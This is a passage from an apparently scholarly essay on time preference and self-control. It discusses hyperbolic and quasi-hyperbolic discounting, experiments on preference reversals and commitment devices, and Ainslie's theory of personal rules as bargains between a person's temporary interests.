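Halevy ran experiments that could separate the three properties, and at least half of his participants were time-consistent. Only about three-quarters of the consistent participants made stationary choices. About half of the inconsistent participants had stationary preferences, so present bias could not explain their inconsistency, and their preferences must have changed between dates for some other reason. The single-sitting experiments therefore can't measure how often people break their plans, and could overestimate or underestimate it.

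Only a study that tests the same people more than once can show whether their preferences reverse as a reward draws near. In *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2020) had 697 high school students from low-income families in China divide money, healthy food and unhealthy food between an earlier and a later date. The students chose once in advance and again on the earlier date. On average, they allotted 4.2% more food and 7% more money to the earlier date when they chose on that date than when they chose in advance. This is a change of mind, but it is small compared with the changes in the juice and film experiments.

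### Can the formula predict when a person will switch?

An exponential discounter can also reverse if she discounts small rewards faster than large ones, and many experiments suggest that people do this. Suppose she discounts the 50 units continuously at a rate of 0.5 per day and the 100 units at 0.4 per day. When the 50 units are available immediately and the 100 units are two days away, the values are 50 and 100e^(−0.8), or 44.9, so she takes the 50. Ten days earlier the values are 0.34 and 0.82, so she plans to wait. Reversals therefore do not prove that discounting is hyperbolic.

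In *In search of the preference reversal zone*, Glautier, Eisenbarth and Macaskill (2022) gave both models a harder test by using them to predict where each person would switch. They first estimated how steeply each participant discounted hypothetical sums of £820 and £1,000, then used each model to calculate the delays at which that person's preference should reverse. They analysed 107 people, after excluding those who answered erratically or did not discount the smaller sum faster.

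Very few of the 107 participants reversed where either model predicted they would. Most chose the smaller sum both when it was immediate and when it was delayed, so they were more impatient than the models implied. The average delay was 4.3 months in the questions used for estimation and 54.4 months in the test. Participants might have reversed at delays shorter than those tested. The hyperbolic model predicted the test choices better for 75 of the 107 participants, but when the researchers fitted the models to all the data together, an exponential model with one discount rate did best.

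Glautier and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Kable and Glimcher added 60 days to both delays. When the hyperbolic formula predicted a reversal, most participants didn't change their preference. Those who did were as likely to become less patient as more patient. The formula describes how steeply people discount on average much better than it predicts what one person will do, so we shouldn't expect to know when someone will give in from measuring her k.

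### Uncertain rewards

People may discount a delayed reward partly because they doubt that they will ever receive it. If the risk of losing it is known and constant, this doubt leads to exponential discounting. Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that the result is different when the risk is unknown. If a reward disappears at a rate λ, its chance of surviving until t is e^(−λt). For a person whose beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the overall chance of survival is

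∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1 / (1 + kt), with λ running from 0 to infinity.

This is the hyperbolic formula again. A reward that has survived a long time was probably never at much risk, so each further day of waiting adds less risk than the day before.

Such a person can violate stationarity and still be time-consistent. Suppose that k = 1 and that the same risk threatens both rewards. Today she prefers 50 now to 100 in two days, but 100 in twelve days to 50 in ten days. If both rewards are still available after ten days, she has learned that the risk is probably low. The chance that the larger reward lasts two more days is now 11/13, so she values it at about 85 and still chooses it over the 50. Asking her to make all these choices in one session would not distinguish her from someone who will later switch to the smaller reward.

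The evidence suggests that doubt about payment is not the whole explanation. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) told participants to assume that hypothetical payments carried no risk, yet impatience still fell sharply as delays grew. They found the same with real food delivery vouchers, which appeared in participants' accounts within hours but could be used only in a particular week. Participants could see even the most delayed voucher, so they had no more reason to distrust it than one they could use immediately.

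### Subadditivity and similarity

In most experiments on discounting, a longer delay before the later reward also means a longer interval between the two rewards. Impatience might therefore depend on the length of the interval rather than on how close it is to the present. Daniel Read proposed in 2001 that people discount more in total over an interval when they consider it in pieces, which he called subadditive discounting.

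For example, a person may regard $100 in a year as equal to $80 in six months, and $80 in six months as equal to $64 now. Asked directly, however, she regards $100 in a year as equal to $75 now. Her impatience per month looks lower over the year than over the first half-year, as it would for a hyperbolic discounter, but nearness to the present is not the cause, because she discounts both half-years by the same 20%. Even at a single moment, her preferences run in a circle, like those of the coffee drinker with the lumps of sugar. She prefers $70 now to $81 in six months, $81 in six months to $100 in a year, and $100 in a year to $70 now.

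Similarity judgements may also cause reversals. Ariel Rubinstein suggested in 2003 that people compare amounts with amounts and dates with dates, and ignore whichever difference seems negligible. Collins, in *Exponential discounting anomalies*, repeats an example from Richard Thaler that shows how this could work. Some people would take one apple today over two tomorrow, but nobody would take one apple in a year over two apples in a year and a day. Today and tomorrow seem different, so the delay counts, but an extra day after a year seems negligible, so people consider only the number of apples.

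Similarity could also explain the juice experiment, since waits of 20 and 25 minutes are more alike than waits of zero and five minutes. Neither similarity nor subadditivity can explain the snacks or the films, because both options in each pair came on the same date.

### Hyperbolic curves without delay

Enke and colleagues tested whether the typical curve has anything to do with time. They asked 500 people to value two kinds of payment: delayed payments, such as $50 in 12 months, and immediate payments described awkwardly, such as $50 shrunk 12 times, each time by 4%. The second kind has a correct value, about $31 in this case, and participants could lose real money by getting it wrong. Since it involves no waiting, impatience should not affect the answers.

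Their answers followed nearly the same curve in both tasks. They undervalued payments that shrank only a few times and overvalued payments that shrank many times. In the delay task, annual impatience fell by 5.6 percentage points for each additional year. The equivalent figure in the shrinking task was 4.8 points, 86% as much. People who gave low values in one task tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.34. When the researchers fitted the β-δ model to the shrinking task, they got a β of 0.85, which would normally count as strong evidence of present bias.

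They think this happens because the calculation is difficult. People who can't easily work out how repeated shrinking or a long delay affects a payment don't adjust their answers enough when the number of repetitions or the length of the delay changes. Two further experiments support this. In one with 645 people, impatience fell much more steeply with delay among participants who were unsure of their valuations. In the other, the researchers wrote the amounts or dates as arithmetic problems, and participants' choices became more hyperbolic. Subadditivity also appeared in the shrinking task, and only among people who were unsure.

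Enke and colleagues conclude that errors cause at least 90% of the decline in impatience. They estimated this by comparing people's confident, consistent choices with their other choices, so the figure could partly reflect other differences between the two groups of choices. The shrinking task is better evidence, because people make the same misjudgement in it even though it involves no delay.

The paper still allows for some present bias. It also compared choices over two intervals of equal length, one starting immediately and the other several months later. Annual impatience was 3 to 4 percentage points lower for the later interval, both with hypothetical money and with real vouchers. In the shrinking task the corresponding difference was in the opposite direction, and people who were unsure of their valuations did not show a larger effect than the others. So most of the curve for money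 appears to come from error, but a small preference for immediate rewards remains.

### How large is present bias?

Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, combined 86 studies that estimated β and δ. After correcting for selective reporting, they put β for money at 0.938 (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972). For other rewards they put it at 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857) and found no sign of selective reporting. Present bias for effort is stronger than for money but weaker than for rewards such as real consumption.

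The corrected estimate for money was 0.87 in a 2021 version and has since moved closer to 1. In *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) examined 220 estimates from 28 articles in which participants divided a budget between dates. They also found present bias on average and modest selective reporting in its favour. The estimates varied widely, mainly with the type of reward, though reward type mattered less after they corrected for selective reporting.

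Experiments with money may underestimate preference reversals because people don't consume money when they receive it. A person who can borrow and save should take whichever payment is worth more at market interest rates, however impatient she is for pleasure. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger avoided this problem in 2015 by having people decide when to do tedious work, first in advance and then again later. Participants who allocated work showed considerably more time inconsistency than those in their companion study with money, who showed very little.

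Money can still be a useful measure. In the experiment with Chinese teenagers, choices about money predicted smoking, drinking, body mass index and school results better than choices about food did. Teenagers from poor families may have little access to credit, so a payment today could be close to consumption for them. Crawford cites a similar case outside the laboratory, Shapiro's study of people who received food stamps once a month and ate 10–15% fewer calories by the end of the month. An exponential discounter would do this only if she valued next year's consumption at 23% of today's, whereas a daily β of 0.91 explains it without any long-run impatience.

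If δ is close to 1, a person prefers the larger reward in advance but the smaller one on the day only if the smaller is worth between β and 1 times the larger. With β at 0.938, she would abandon a plan to wait for $100 if she could have $95 now, but not if she could have $90. With β at 0.75, she would give up 100 units of some later pleasure for 80 immediate ones. She would take 50 units now over 100 later only if her β were below 0.5, which is lower than either average. A smoker with the average β of 0.75 would break her Sunday resolution only if she had thought on Sunday that the cigarette was worth at least three-quarters as much as abstaining. If she had thought abstaining was worth twice as much, she would lapse only if her present bias were much stronger than average or she had a craving that she had not allowed for.

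## Do people pay to restrict their own later choices?

A smoker who expects to break her Sunday resolution can give a friend $50 that day and let the friend keep it if she smokes on Monday. This is a commitment device, an arrangement by which a person restricts or penalises her own later choices. Demand for such devices is better evidence of inner conflict than impatience or a change of mind. A very impatient person can still be time-consistent, and someone who changes her mind on Monday may have learned something that she would have accepted as a good reason on Sunday. But a smoker who pays on Sunday to make smoking harder on Monday apparently expects to want the cigarette and already opposes that preference.

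Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) connected this behaviour to discounting. Alfred Marshall had already noticed that poor people bought coal and alcohol in small amounts when a larger stock would have been cheaper, but according to *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, Strotz was the first theorist to explain why people might need such restraints. Anyone who doesn't discount at a constant rate will tend to abandon her own plans, and Strotz described two ways of dealing with this. She can precommit by removing later options or attaching a penalty to them, or she can plan consistently by choosing the best plan that she will actually follow.

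Strotz cited his own salary as an example of precommitment. He had it paid over twelve months each year when he could have had it over nine and earned interest. He also mentioned savings clubs with poor returns, and joining the army. He expected people to regret such commitments later, at least for a while, because otherwise the commitments would have had no purpose. Commitments can also favour the present, as when someone buys a car on credit to enjoy now and obliges herself to pay for it later.

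Strotz was puzzled that people don't precommit more often. His explanation was that they don't know exactly what they will want or what opportunities they will have, so they also pay to keep their options open.

### Three planners at a gym

A person who knows that her preferences will change may behave very differently from one who doesn't. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a simple example. Buying a gym membership costs 1 unit now, exercising costs 16 units one step later, and the benefits of exercise are worth 30 units one step after that. Going home is worth 0. The person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so at the start the whole plan is worth

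−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1.

She therefore prefers it to going home. But after she has bought the membership, exercising is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1,

and she would rather go home. What she does depends on what kind of planner she is:

- A naive planner doesn't foresee the change. She buys the membership and then goes home without exercising.
- A sophisticated planner foresees that she would go home after buying the membership, which would leave her with a loss of 1. She goes straight home without buying it.
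- A resolute planner keeps to the ranking she had at the start. She buys the membership and exercises.

Only the sophisticated planner has a reason to pay for commitment. Suppose the gym offers to fine her 2 units if she buys a membership and goes home without exercising. Exercising (−1) is then better than going home (−2), so she will exercise. She can now carry out her original plan, and she would pay up to 1 unit at the start to make that possible. The naive planner thinks she will exercise anyway, and the resolute planner really will, so neither would pay for the threat of a fine. Someone who turns down a commitment device may therefore have excellent self-control or may be unaware of her own weakness.

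### Pigeons that remove a temptation

Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green reported in 1972 that pigeons will sometimes commit themselves in advance to a larger, later reward. When the birds could choose between 2 seconds of access to food immediately and 4 seconds of access after a 4-second delay, they took the immediate food. In another part of the session, they first chose between two keys. After a waiting period, one key led to the same choice, and the other led only to the larger, delayed reward. The birds preferred the key that led to the choice when the waiting period was short, but as the researchers lengthened it, they came to prefer the key that led only to the larger reward.

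In *Impulse control in pigeons*, Ainslie (1974) gave pigeons a small amount of food immediately if they pecked a key, and a larger amount later if they didn't. Most of them pecked on more than 95% of trials. Ainslie then added a key of another colour, which they could peck earlier to prevent the tempting option from appearing. Three of the ten birds did so consistently. They did not peck the early key when it had no effect on the later option, so they weren't simply attracted to it.

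*Restricting Temptations* describes a similar experiment with men, who could see a mildly appealing erotic image at once or wait for one they had rated highly. In one task they could commit to waiting by removing the immediate option in advance, and in another they had to resist it throughout the wait. They waited for the better image more often when they could commit, and the more impulsive men benefited most.

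The pigeons can use a commitment device without any concept of temptation or of their own weakness. Over many trials, a bird can learn that one key usually leads to a small reward and the other to a large one. While both rewards are still distant, it prefers the large one, so it pecks the key that leads to the large reward.

### Savings, smoking and data entry

Everyday commitments are hard to interpret because they usually have other uses. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* gives the example of a student who goes to the library to start a term paper so that she won't be tempted to watch television or see friends. But she may also want a quiet desk. Economists have therefore offered people contracts that would be pointless for someone who trusted their own later choices.

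*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) lists 33 studies that offered people free contracts to restrict their later choices. On average, 37% of people accepted a contract with a penalty, and 45% accepted one that removed an option.

Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered some of its clients an account called SEED. Clients could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or savings total they had chosen, and they earned no extra interest for accepting this restriction. Twenty-eight percent of those offered SEED opened an account. After a year, average balances had grown 81 percentage points more among everyone offered SEED than in the control group. Self-control may not have been the clients' only motive, since a locked account also protects savings from relatives who ask for money.

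Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tested a harsher contract, CARES, on smokers in the Philippines. Smokers deposited their own money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. Anyone who failed lost the deposit to charity. Only 11% of those offered the contract signed up, but the whole group offered it was 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group, and the effect persisted in a surprise test at twelve months. If the offer influenced only the people who accepted it, about 27% of them (3 out of 11) quit because of the contract.

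Supreet Kaur, Michael Kremer and Sendhil Mullainathan studied data-entry workers in India who were paid for each piece of work. The workers could choose a contract that paid the usual rate if they reached a target they set themselves and half that rate if they missed it. This contract could never pay more than the standard one for the same output, yet workers chose it 36% of the time. Offering it raised average output by about 2%. Workers whose effort rose most as payday approached were also more likely to choose the contract and gained more from it. This is some of the best evidence that people use commitment to control their impatience, because the researchers observed both the impatience and the demand for commitment in the same workers.

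### Paying for the gym and staying at home

People who pay for underused gym memberships might also seem to be committing themselves to exercise. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier examined the records of more than 7,700 members of three American health clubs. Members on a monthly contract paid over $70 a month for about four visits, or more than $17 a visit, when they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit.

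The members' behavior fits a naive planner better than a sophisticated one. They expected to go about twice as often as they did, and many let months pass between their last visit and cancelling the contract. A sophisticated planner could have a reason to overpay, because each visit is free once she has paid the monthly fee, which makes her more likely to go. But if the members were naive, they were paying for visits they wrongly expected to make, and their overpayment isn't evidence that they wanted to restrain themselves.

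### Low prices and broken contracts

People who accept a free offer to restrict their later choices are often unwilling to pay for it. In the 2015 experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger on tedious work, 59% of participants chose to bind themselves to their earlier plan when doing so was free, but most of them would not pay even 25 cents for it. Similarly, in the studies that Carrera and colleagues list, an average of 47% of participants accepted a penalty contract when the researchers had supplied the money at stake, compared with 22% when participants risked their own.

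Many people who commit themselves still fail to follow through. In *When Commitment Fails* (2019), Anett John offered low-income savers an account with regular instalments and let them choose their own savings plan and penalty. The average effect on bank savings was large, but 55% of the clients defaulted and lost money. John suggests they may have chosen penalties that were too small.

The gym example shows how this can happen to someone who only partly foresees her change of preference. Suppose she expects exercise to be worth −0.5 to her after she buys the membership, but it will be worth −1. She agrees to a fine of 0.75 for not going, thinking it will be enough to make her go. When the time comes, she would rather pay the fine than exercise, so she loses both the fine and the price of the membership. A naive planner, who doesn't foresee the change at all, would lose only the price of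 the membership.

### Contracts to exercise more and less

The experiment by Carrera and colleagues raises a more serious doubt about whether people who accept a commitment device want one at all. The researchers offered members of a gym in the American Midwest a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they made at least 8, 12 or 16 visits in the next four weeks. They also offered opposite contracts, which paid the $80 only if members made *fewer* visits than the specified number. All 1,248 participants saw the contracts for 12 visits, and 849 also saw those for 8 and 16.

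| Number of visits | Chose "at least" | Chose "fewer than" | Of those who chose "at least", also chose "fewer than" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64% | 34% | 47% |
| 12 | 49% | 31% | 43% |
| 16 | 32% | 27% | 43% |

A person who wants to make herself exercise more has no reason to accept a penalty for exercising. Yet nearly half of those who accepted the first contract also accepted its opposite, and they were more likely to do so than other participants. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. Only 1.8% of participants chose $0 over a larger certain sum in an attention check, and 95% answered two arithmetic questions correctly. Carrera and colleagues suggest that people misjudge what a complicated contract is worth to them, or like to say yes to an offer.

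Error is a simpler explanation for these people's choices than subagents are. If one part of each person wanted more exercise and another part wanted less, control would have had to pass from one to the other during a single questionnaire, and the results give no independent sign that it did. Even random errors can make demand look much higher than it is. If 5% of people want a contract and 10% of all choices are mistakes, 14% will accept it (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95%).

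The researchers also told some participants how often they had been to the gym, and that members tended to overestimate their future visits. This reduced acceptance by 8 percentage points for contracts to visit more often. It should have increased acceptance if people accept commitment contracts because they know their own weakness.

Strotz's point about uncertainty helps to explain this. A member who falls ill or has to work late would lose $80 for missing visits she had good reason to miss. The more she doubts her self-control, the more often she expects to lose the money for no good reason as well. In a simplified model with one visit and evenly spread costs, Carrera and colleagues find that even moderate uncertainty removes most demand for commitment. If the cost of going exceeds the benefit at least 20% of the time, nobody who believes her β is 0.8 or higher should want a commitment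 device. They estimate that participants' average β was 0.55, but that participants on average believed it was 0.84. Most of them should therefore have refused the contracts.

When the researchers randomly assigned some people to the 12-visit contract, attendance rose by 3.5 visits among those who had wanted it and by 4.0 among those who hadn't. About 35% of the people who accepted a contract missed its target. After counting the lost money and the last-minute rush to meet the target, the researchers estimated that people who accepted a contract were worse off by an average of about $8 to $19, depending on the number of visits it required.

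### A better measure of demand

The same experiment nevertheless gives some evidence that people will pay to change what they do later. Suppose a member expects to go to the gym eight times. A reward of an extra dollar per visit would earn her about $8, so she should pay about $8 for it if she is content with how often she expects to go. If she would pay much more, she must value the extra visits the reward would encourage.

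On average, participants expected to make 12.9 visits if paid $1 per visit, but would pay $18.30 for this incentive, $5.38 more than they expected to earn from it. Some of the excess may come from a general liking for incentives. Carrera and colleagues therefore left out the $1 offer and estimated that participants would pay $1.78 for each additional visit. The reminder about overestimating attendance *increased* this premium, as expected if the premium measures awareness of a self-control problem. Errors also matter less here, because overestimates and underestimates of an incentive's value tend to cancel out in an average, while mistaken yes-or-no choices may not.

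At least some people foresee making choices that they would prefer not to make, and will pay a modest amount to change them. The share who accept a commitment contract is a poor estimate of how many people make such choices. It includes people who accept by mistake, and it leaves out those who don't foresee the problem and those who do but need flexibility.

### Commitment without several agents

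Strotz wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". He compared a person to a family of brothers in which the oldest decides each year how to divide the income from an estate, then dies and leaves the decision to the next. The brothers have different interests, but only one is in charge at a time. The sophisticated planner at the gym is even less divided than this family, because her values and her discount formula stay the same. Her demand for commitment fits the idea of successive states of preference, but doesn't show that two subagents are active in her at the same time.

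A person may want a commitment device even when her preferences never change. A dieter who knows she will refuse dessert, but finds refusing unpleasant, may pay more to eat at a restaurant that doesn't serve it. Her appetite conflicts with her concern for her health, but she prefers that restaurant both beforehand and during the meal.

The kind of device a person chooses can help separate these cases. The dieter benefits if someone removes the dessert, but a fine for eating it is of little use to her, since she would have refused it anyway and it would still be in front of her. The planner at the gym benefits from a fine because she would go home without it. Knowingly paying for a penalty is therefore better evidence that a person expects her preference to reverse than paying to have an option removed.

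## Can temporary interests strike bargains with one another?

Many people resist temptation without a fine, a contract or a locked account. A smoker may tell herself that she no longer smokes and walk past the shop. If her preference reverses as she gets close to the cigarette, it is unclear what stops her from buying it. Ainslie thinks she treats today's choice as a precedent for later ones, so that much more than one cigarette is at stake. He calls the wider theory picoeconomics because it applies economic reasoning to conflicts within one person, a smaller scale than that of microeconomics.

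### Interests

The theory starts from reward, which is anything that makes a person more likely to repeat the behaviour it follows, whether or not she enjoys it. Ainslie's *Annotated Bibliography* defines an interest as a set of behaviours that have developed to reach a particular goal. A smoker's interest in nicotine might include buying cigarettes, finding reasons to step outside and telling herself that one cigarette won't hurt. Her interest in healthy lungs might include running and avoiding the smokers at a party.

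Under hyperbolic discounting, a smoker's interest in health prevails while the next cigarette is distant, and her interest in nicotine prevails when it is close, so both interests persist. Her efforts to protect her health will therefore often fail unless she takes some precaution against what she will want later. Ainslie lists four kinds of precaution: external commitment, turning attention away from the temptation, stopping an emotion before it builds up, and personal rules. The interest in nicotine can adapt too. In a review of Ainslie's *Breakdown of Will*, Scott-Kakures imagines a man who has told everyone he is giving up cigarettes and then starts taking long solitary drives in the country.

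An interest is long-range or short-range only in comparison with another. In *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, Ainslie (2012) gives the example of someone who wants revenge on a rival. This wish threatens her long-term relationships, but she also has to defend it against panic and the urge to act too soon.

Temporary interests don't qualify as subagents, because they have no information of their own. They bargain in the sense that what a person does at one time depends on what she expects to prefer at other times.

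### Seven choices at once

Consider again the choice between 50 units now and 100 units two days later, with k at 1 per day. Taken alone, it favours the smaller reward by 50 to 33.3. Now suppose the same choice comes up every three days, seven times in all, and the person has to settle all seven today. The smaller rewards are together worth

50 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/7 + 1/10 + 1/13 + 1/16 + 1/19) = 84.2,

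and the larger ones are worth

100 × (1/3 + 1/6 + 1/9 + 1/12 + 1/15 + 1/18 + 1/21) = 86.4.

She now prefers the larger rewards, although she discounts each of them exactly as before. The smaller reward is worth more to her only in the first pair, where it is immediate. In the second pair the smaller reward is worth 12.5 and the larger 16.7, and the larger is also worth more in every later pair. These differences gradually offset the first pair. Over five choices the larger rewards still total less than the smaller ones (76.1 against 78.5), and over six the totals are almost equal (81.7 against 81.6).

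An exponential discounter gains nothing from bundling her choices in this way. If the larger reward in the first pair is worth 0.9 times the smaller one to her, the same is true of every pair, so the larger rewards together are also worth 0.9 times the smaller ones together.

### A prisoner's dilemma with oneself

A smoker usually doesn't have to make all seven choices at once, so she can take the 50 units today and resolve to wait on the other six occasions. The table shows what each combination is worth to her today.

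| | Waits on all six later occasions | Waits on none of them |
|---|---|---|
| Waits today | 86.4 | 67.6 |
| Takes the 50 today | 103.1 | 84.2 |

These values form a prisoner's dilemma. In the original story, each of two suspects does better by confessing, whatever the other does. But both do worse if they both confess than if they both stay silent. Here, taking the 50 today gains her 16.7 units whatever she does later, but if she reasons this way every time, she ends up with 84.2 instead of 86.4.

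Two people who play this game repeatedly can cooperate because each fears that the other will retaliate. A person's later self cannot punish her earlier self, but according to Ainslie, a lapse has an effect similar to retaliation because it makes later restraint look pointless. A recovering alcoholic who takes one drink loses some of her confidence that she will stay sober, and without that confidence she has little reason not to get drunk tonight.

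A personal rule is a policy she imposes on herself, under which each choice counts as a precedent for later choices of the same kind. If we assume that she will wait on either all six later occasions or none, waiting on all of them is worth an extra 18.8 units to her today. Waiting today loses her 16.7 units, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance that she will wait later by at least 88 percentage points. With thirty choices instead of seven, waiting on all the later ones is worth an extra 41 units, so a rise of 41 points is enough.

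A rule for exactly seven choices would also be fragile. On the seventh occasion she has no later choices to protect, so she takes the 50. If she foresees this on the sixth, waiting then protects nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier choice, back to the first. A rule such as "I don't smoke" avoids this problem because it has no last occasion.

John Monterosso and Ainslie devised a thought experiment to show that precedent is what matters. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette, and an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she does now. Refusing the cigarette then seems pointless. If the angel tells her instead that she will never smoke again after today, the cigarette seems harmless. In both cases she knows which column of the table she is in, and smoking is the better choice in either one. She has a reason to abstain only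 while her later choices are in doubt.

### Does bargaining require hyperbolic curves?

Ainslie argues that β-δ curves suit this mechanism poorly because distant rewards add too little to the total. He treats the δ part of a β-δ curve as exponential, and compares hyperbolic and exponential discounters who both value a reward of 10 units at 1 unit when it is 10 periods away. If there are four such rewards, one every 10 periods, the hyperbolic discounter values them at 2.15 units in total and the exponential discounter at 1.11. Increasing the number of rewards to ten raises the hyperbolic total to 3.08 but leaves the exponential total at 1.11.

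This comparison assumes a low δ. Suppose that β is 0.3 and δ is 1. In a single choice, the smaller reward is worth 50 and the larger one 30. If the person bundles three choices, the smaller rewards are worth 50 + 15 + 15 = 80 and the larger ones 3 × 30 = 90, so three choices are enough, whereas the hyperbolic discounter needed six. Bundling works here because β reduces the value of every reward except the first small one. If δ is 0.8 per day, however, the smaller rewards are worth more even in an endless series, by 65.7 to 39.3.

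Ainslie concedes in a note that a person with β-δ preferences could treat her choice as a test case if her long-run discounting were already shallow. But he replies that shallow discounting itself needs explaining. He thinks people are born with steep curves and learn to be patient, partly by bundling their choices. That may be right about children, but β-δ curves could still describe adults. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole built a model of personal rules on β-δ preferences in 2004. So personal rules could still work even if most of the hyperbolic curve for money comes from error, as Enke and colleagues found, though they require some present bias.

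### Experiments on bundled choices

Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested bundling on students in 2001. They used an auction to find the smallest early payment that each student preferred to a larger, later one. Some students then made five such choices separately, several days apart, while others made all five at the time of the first. A much larger proportion of students chose the later payments when they made all five choices at once, and the same happened when the rewards were slices of pizza.

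Ainslie and Monterosso found a similar effect in rats choosing between a small, early amount of sugar water and a larger, later one. When the two were about equally attractive, the rats chose the larger amount more often if one choice settled the next three trials. The effect therefore probably does not depend on culture or on understanding rules.

These results show that animals and people add up delayed rewards roughly as the theory predicts. They don't show bargaining, because anyone who makes five choices at once has committed herself and can't make an exception later. They also don't favour hyperbolic curves over β-δ curves, since both can predict greater patience.

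A third group in the student experiment provided a closer test of a personal rule. These students were free to choose differently each time, but the researchers told them that their present choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time. They were more patient than the students who were not told this, but less patient than those who made all five choices at once. They may have guessed which answer the experimenters hoped for, although that would not explain the rats' behavior.

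Andre Hofmeyr and colleagues adapted the experiment for student smokers and non-smokers, who chose every two weeks between money in one day and more money in ten days. The smokers became more patient when they made all their choices at once, and when the researchers merely suggested that the first choice would predict the rest. Neither change made the non-smokers more patient. Ainslie suggests that the non-smokers were already controlling their impatience by other means.

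In a later article, *Willpower with and without effort* (2021), Ainslie admits that the effects in people "have not been dramatic", and points out that the series were short and the rewards small. He also describes an experiment by Yves Le Yaouanq and Peter Schwardmann in which 200 adults did long, boring tasks twice, a week apart. Before the first task, the researchers asked participants how much they expected to revise their plans and predictions for the second. Someone who sees her behaviour as a precedent should expect to learn from the first task, but the participants showed little awareness of this. Ainslie replies that nobody had asked them to control themselves, so they probably didn't regard their plans as resolutions. The reply is fair, but the main claim still has little direct experimental support.

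### What personal rules cost

Ainslie thinks personal rules also cause some of the troubles people blame on weak will. One is the rationalised exception. An alcoholic may decide that a drink on New Year's Eve won't affect the rest of the year. If she is right, the same could be true of her birthday, a friend's birthday and Saturdays. A good excuse does no harm if it is rare enough, so people who are tempted often look for one.

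Some rules are easier to defend because they have what Ainslie calls a bright line, a boundary that nobody could confuse with another. Smokers can draw one between some smoking and none, but dieters have to eat something, and any limit they choose can look arbitrary. Ainslie cites studies in which most smokers and about half of alcoholics eventually quit, while only 5% of overweight dieters lost weight in the long term. The contrast fits his theory, though dieters may also fail for metabolic reasons.

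Rules can become compulsive as well. If every choice is a precedent, a person may keep to a rule even when breaking it would do her good, because she fears losing control elsewhere. Ainslie counts miserliness and overwork as examples, and compares the result to an old bureaucracy bound by its past decisions. In his survey of college students and jail inmates, those who said they found personal rules useful also tended to report compulsive traits. We can't tell from the survey whether the rules caused the traits or people with those traits preferred rules. Scott-Kakures adds, from Ainslie's book, that rules encourage self-deception, since a lapse that a person doesn't notice sets no precedent, and that they can dull the appetite on which enjoyment depends.

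The remaining drawback is that a rule can collapse after one lapse. The Victorian psychologist Alexander Bain, whom Ainslie (2003) quotes in *A Selectionist Model of the Ego*, wrote that each failure cancels the benefit of many earlier successes. Clinicians call the sudden loss of confidence after a lapse the abstinence violation effect, and have described it in smokers, dieters, binge eaters and alcoholics. Ainslie also cites a 1977 study by Stephen Maisto and colleagues in which people had cravings after they believed they had drunk alcohol, whether or not they had. This suggests that expectations matter, and not only the drink itself, as Ainslie's theory requires.

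A person can also limit the damage by giving up part of a rule. Ainslie describes a student who tries to speak in class and loses her nerve. Further failures might make her doubt her courage in general, so she decides she can't speak in class. This protects her confidence elsewhere, but she stops trying to speak there.

### Bratman's objection

The philosopher Michael Bratman questioned in 1999 whether a precedent of this kind gives anyone a reason to act. As Scott-Kakures explains the worry, a smoker who abstained yesterday may reason that she faces the same choice today and will therefore abstain again. She seems to be predicting what she will do rather than deciding what to do. Yesterday's abstention is evidence of how she will act today, but it doesn't make abstaining today any better.

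If a present choice is evidence about later ones but does not cause them, abstaining for the sake of the evidence would be a mistake. Someone who skips a blood test avoids evidence of illness but is no healthier for it. Similarly, if the smoker's character already settles what she will do for the rest of the year, refusing today's cigarette gives her evidence that she will refuse later ones but does not cause her to refuse them.

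Ainslie's reply depends on what he calls recursive self-prediction, in which a person's forecast of her own behaviour affects that behaviour. When the smoker remembers a lapse, she becomes less confident that she will keep her rule. She then has less to gain by abstaining, because one more day of restraint seems unlikely to start a long series, and so another lapse becomes more likely. The first lapse is therefore evidence of later ones and also, through her memory of it, one of their causes. Similarly, when people with insomnia notice that they are still awake, this helps to keep them awake.

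Ainslie's view that people treat their choices as precedents answers the claim that present choices have no influence on later ones, but it does not fully answer Bratman's question about reasons. A smoker's restraint today influences her choice tomorrow only if she still treats her choices as precedents then, and she will do so only if she expects to keep doing so afterwards. Two smokers with the same discount curve can therefore differ in whether they have this reason to abstain, because one expects her restraint to last and the other expects to relapse. Each may turn out to be right. Ainslie accepts that his theory therefore can't predict a unique choice from a person's incentives. People may really behave this way, but the theory is harder to refute as a result.

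Scott-Kakures also objects that hyperbolic discounting explains a change of preference over time, not akrasia. Ainslie answers that the akratic smoker's judgement against smoking is a weak personal rule, which she states as a belief about value to make it more stable. If so, her conflict is between a rule and a temptation that are present at the same time. But someone can surely judge one action better than another without having a rule about it, as Austin's guest at the college dinner does.

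### Criticisms of the 2021 article

In a 2021 article, Ainslie divides willpower into resolve and suppression, and compares them to two ways of protecting an unpopular measure in a legislature. Resolve is like attaching the measure to a more popular bill, because a personal rule ties today's restraint to a series of larger rewards. Suppression, in which people avoid thinking about a temptation, is like refusing to let the measure's opponents speak. Ainslie argues that only resolve can last, because people eventually reconsider whatever they have suppressed.

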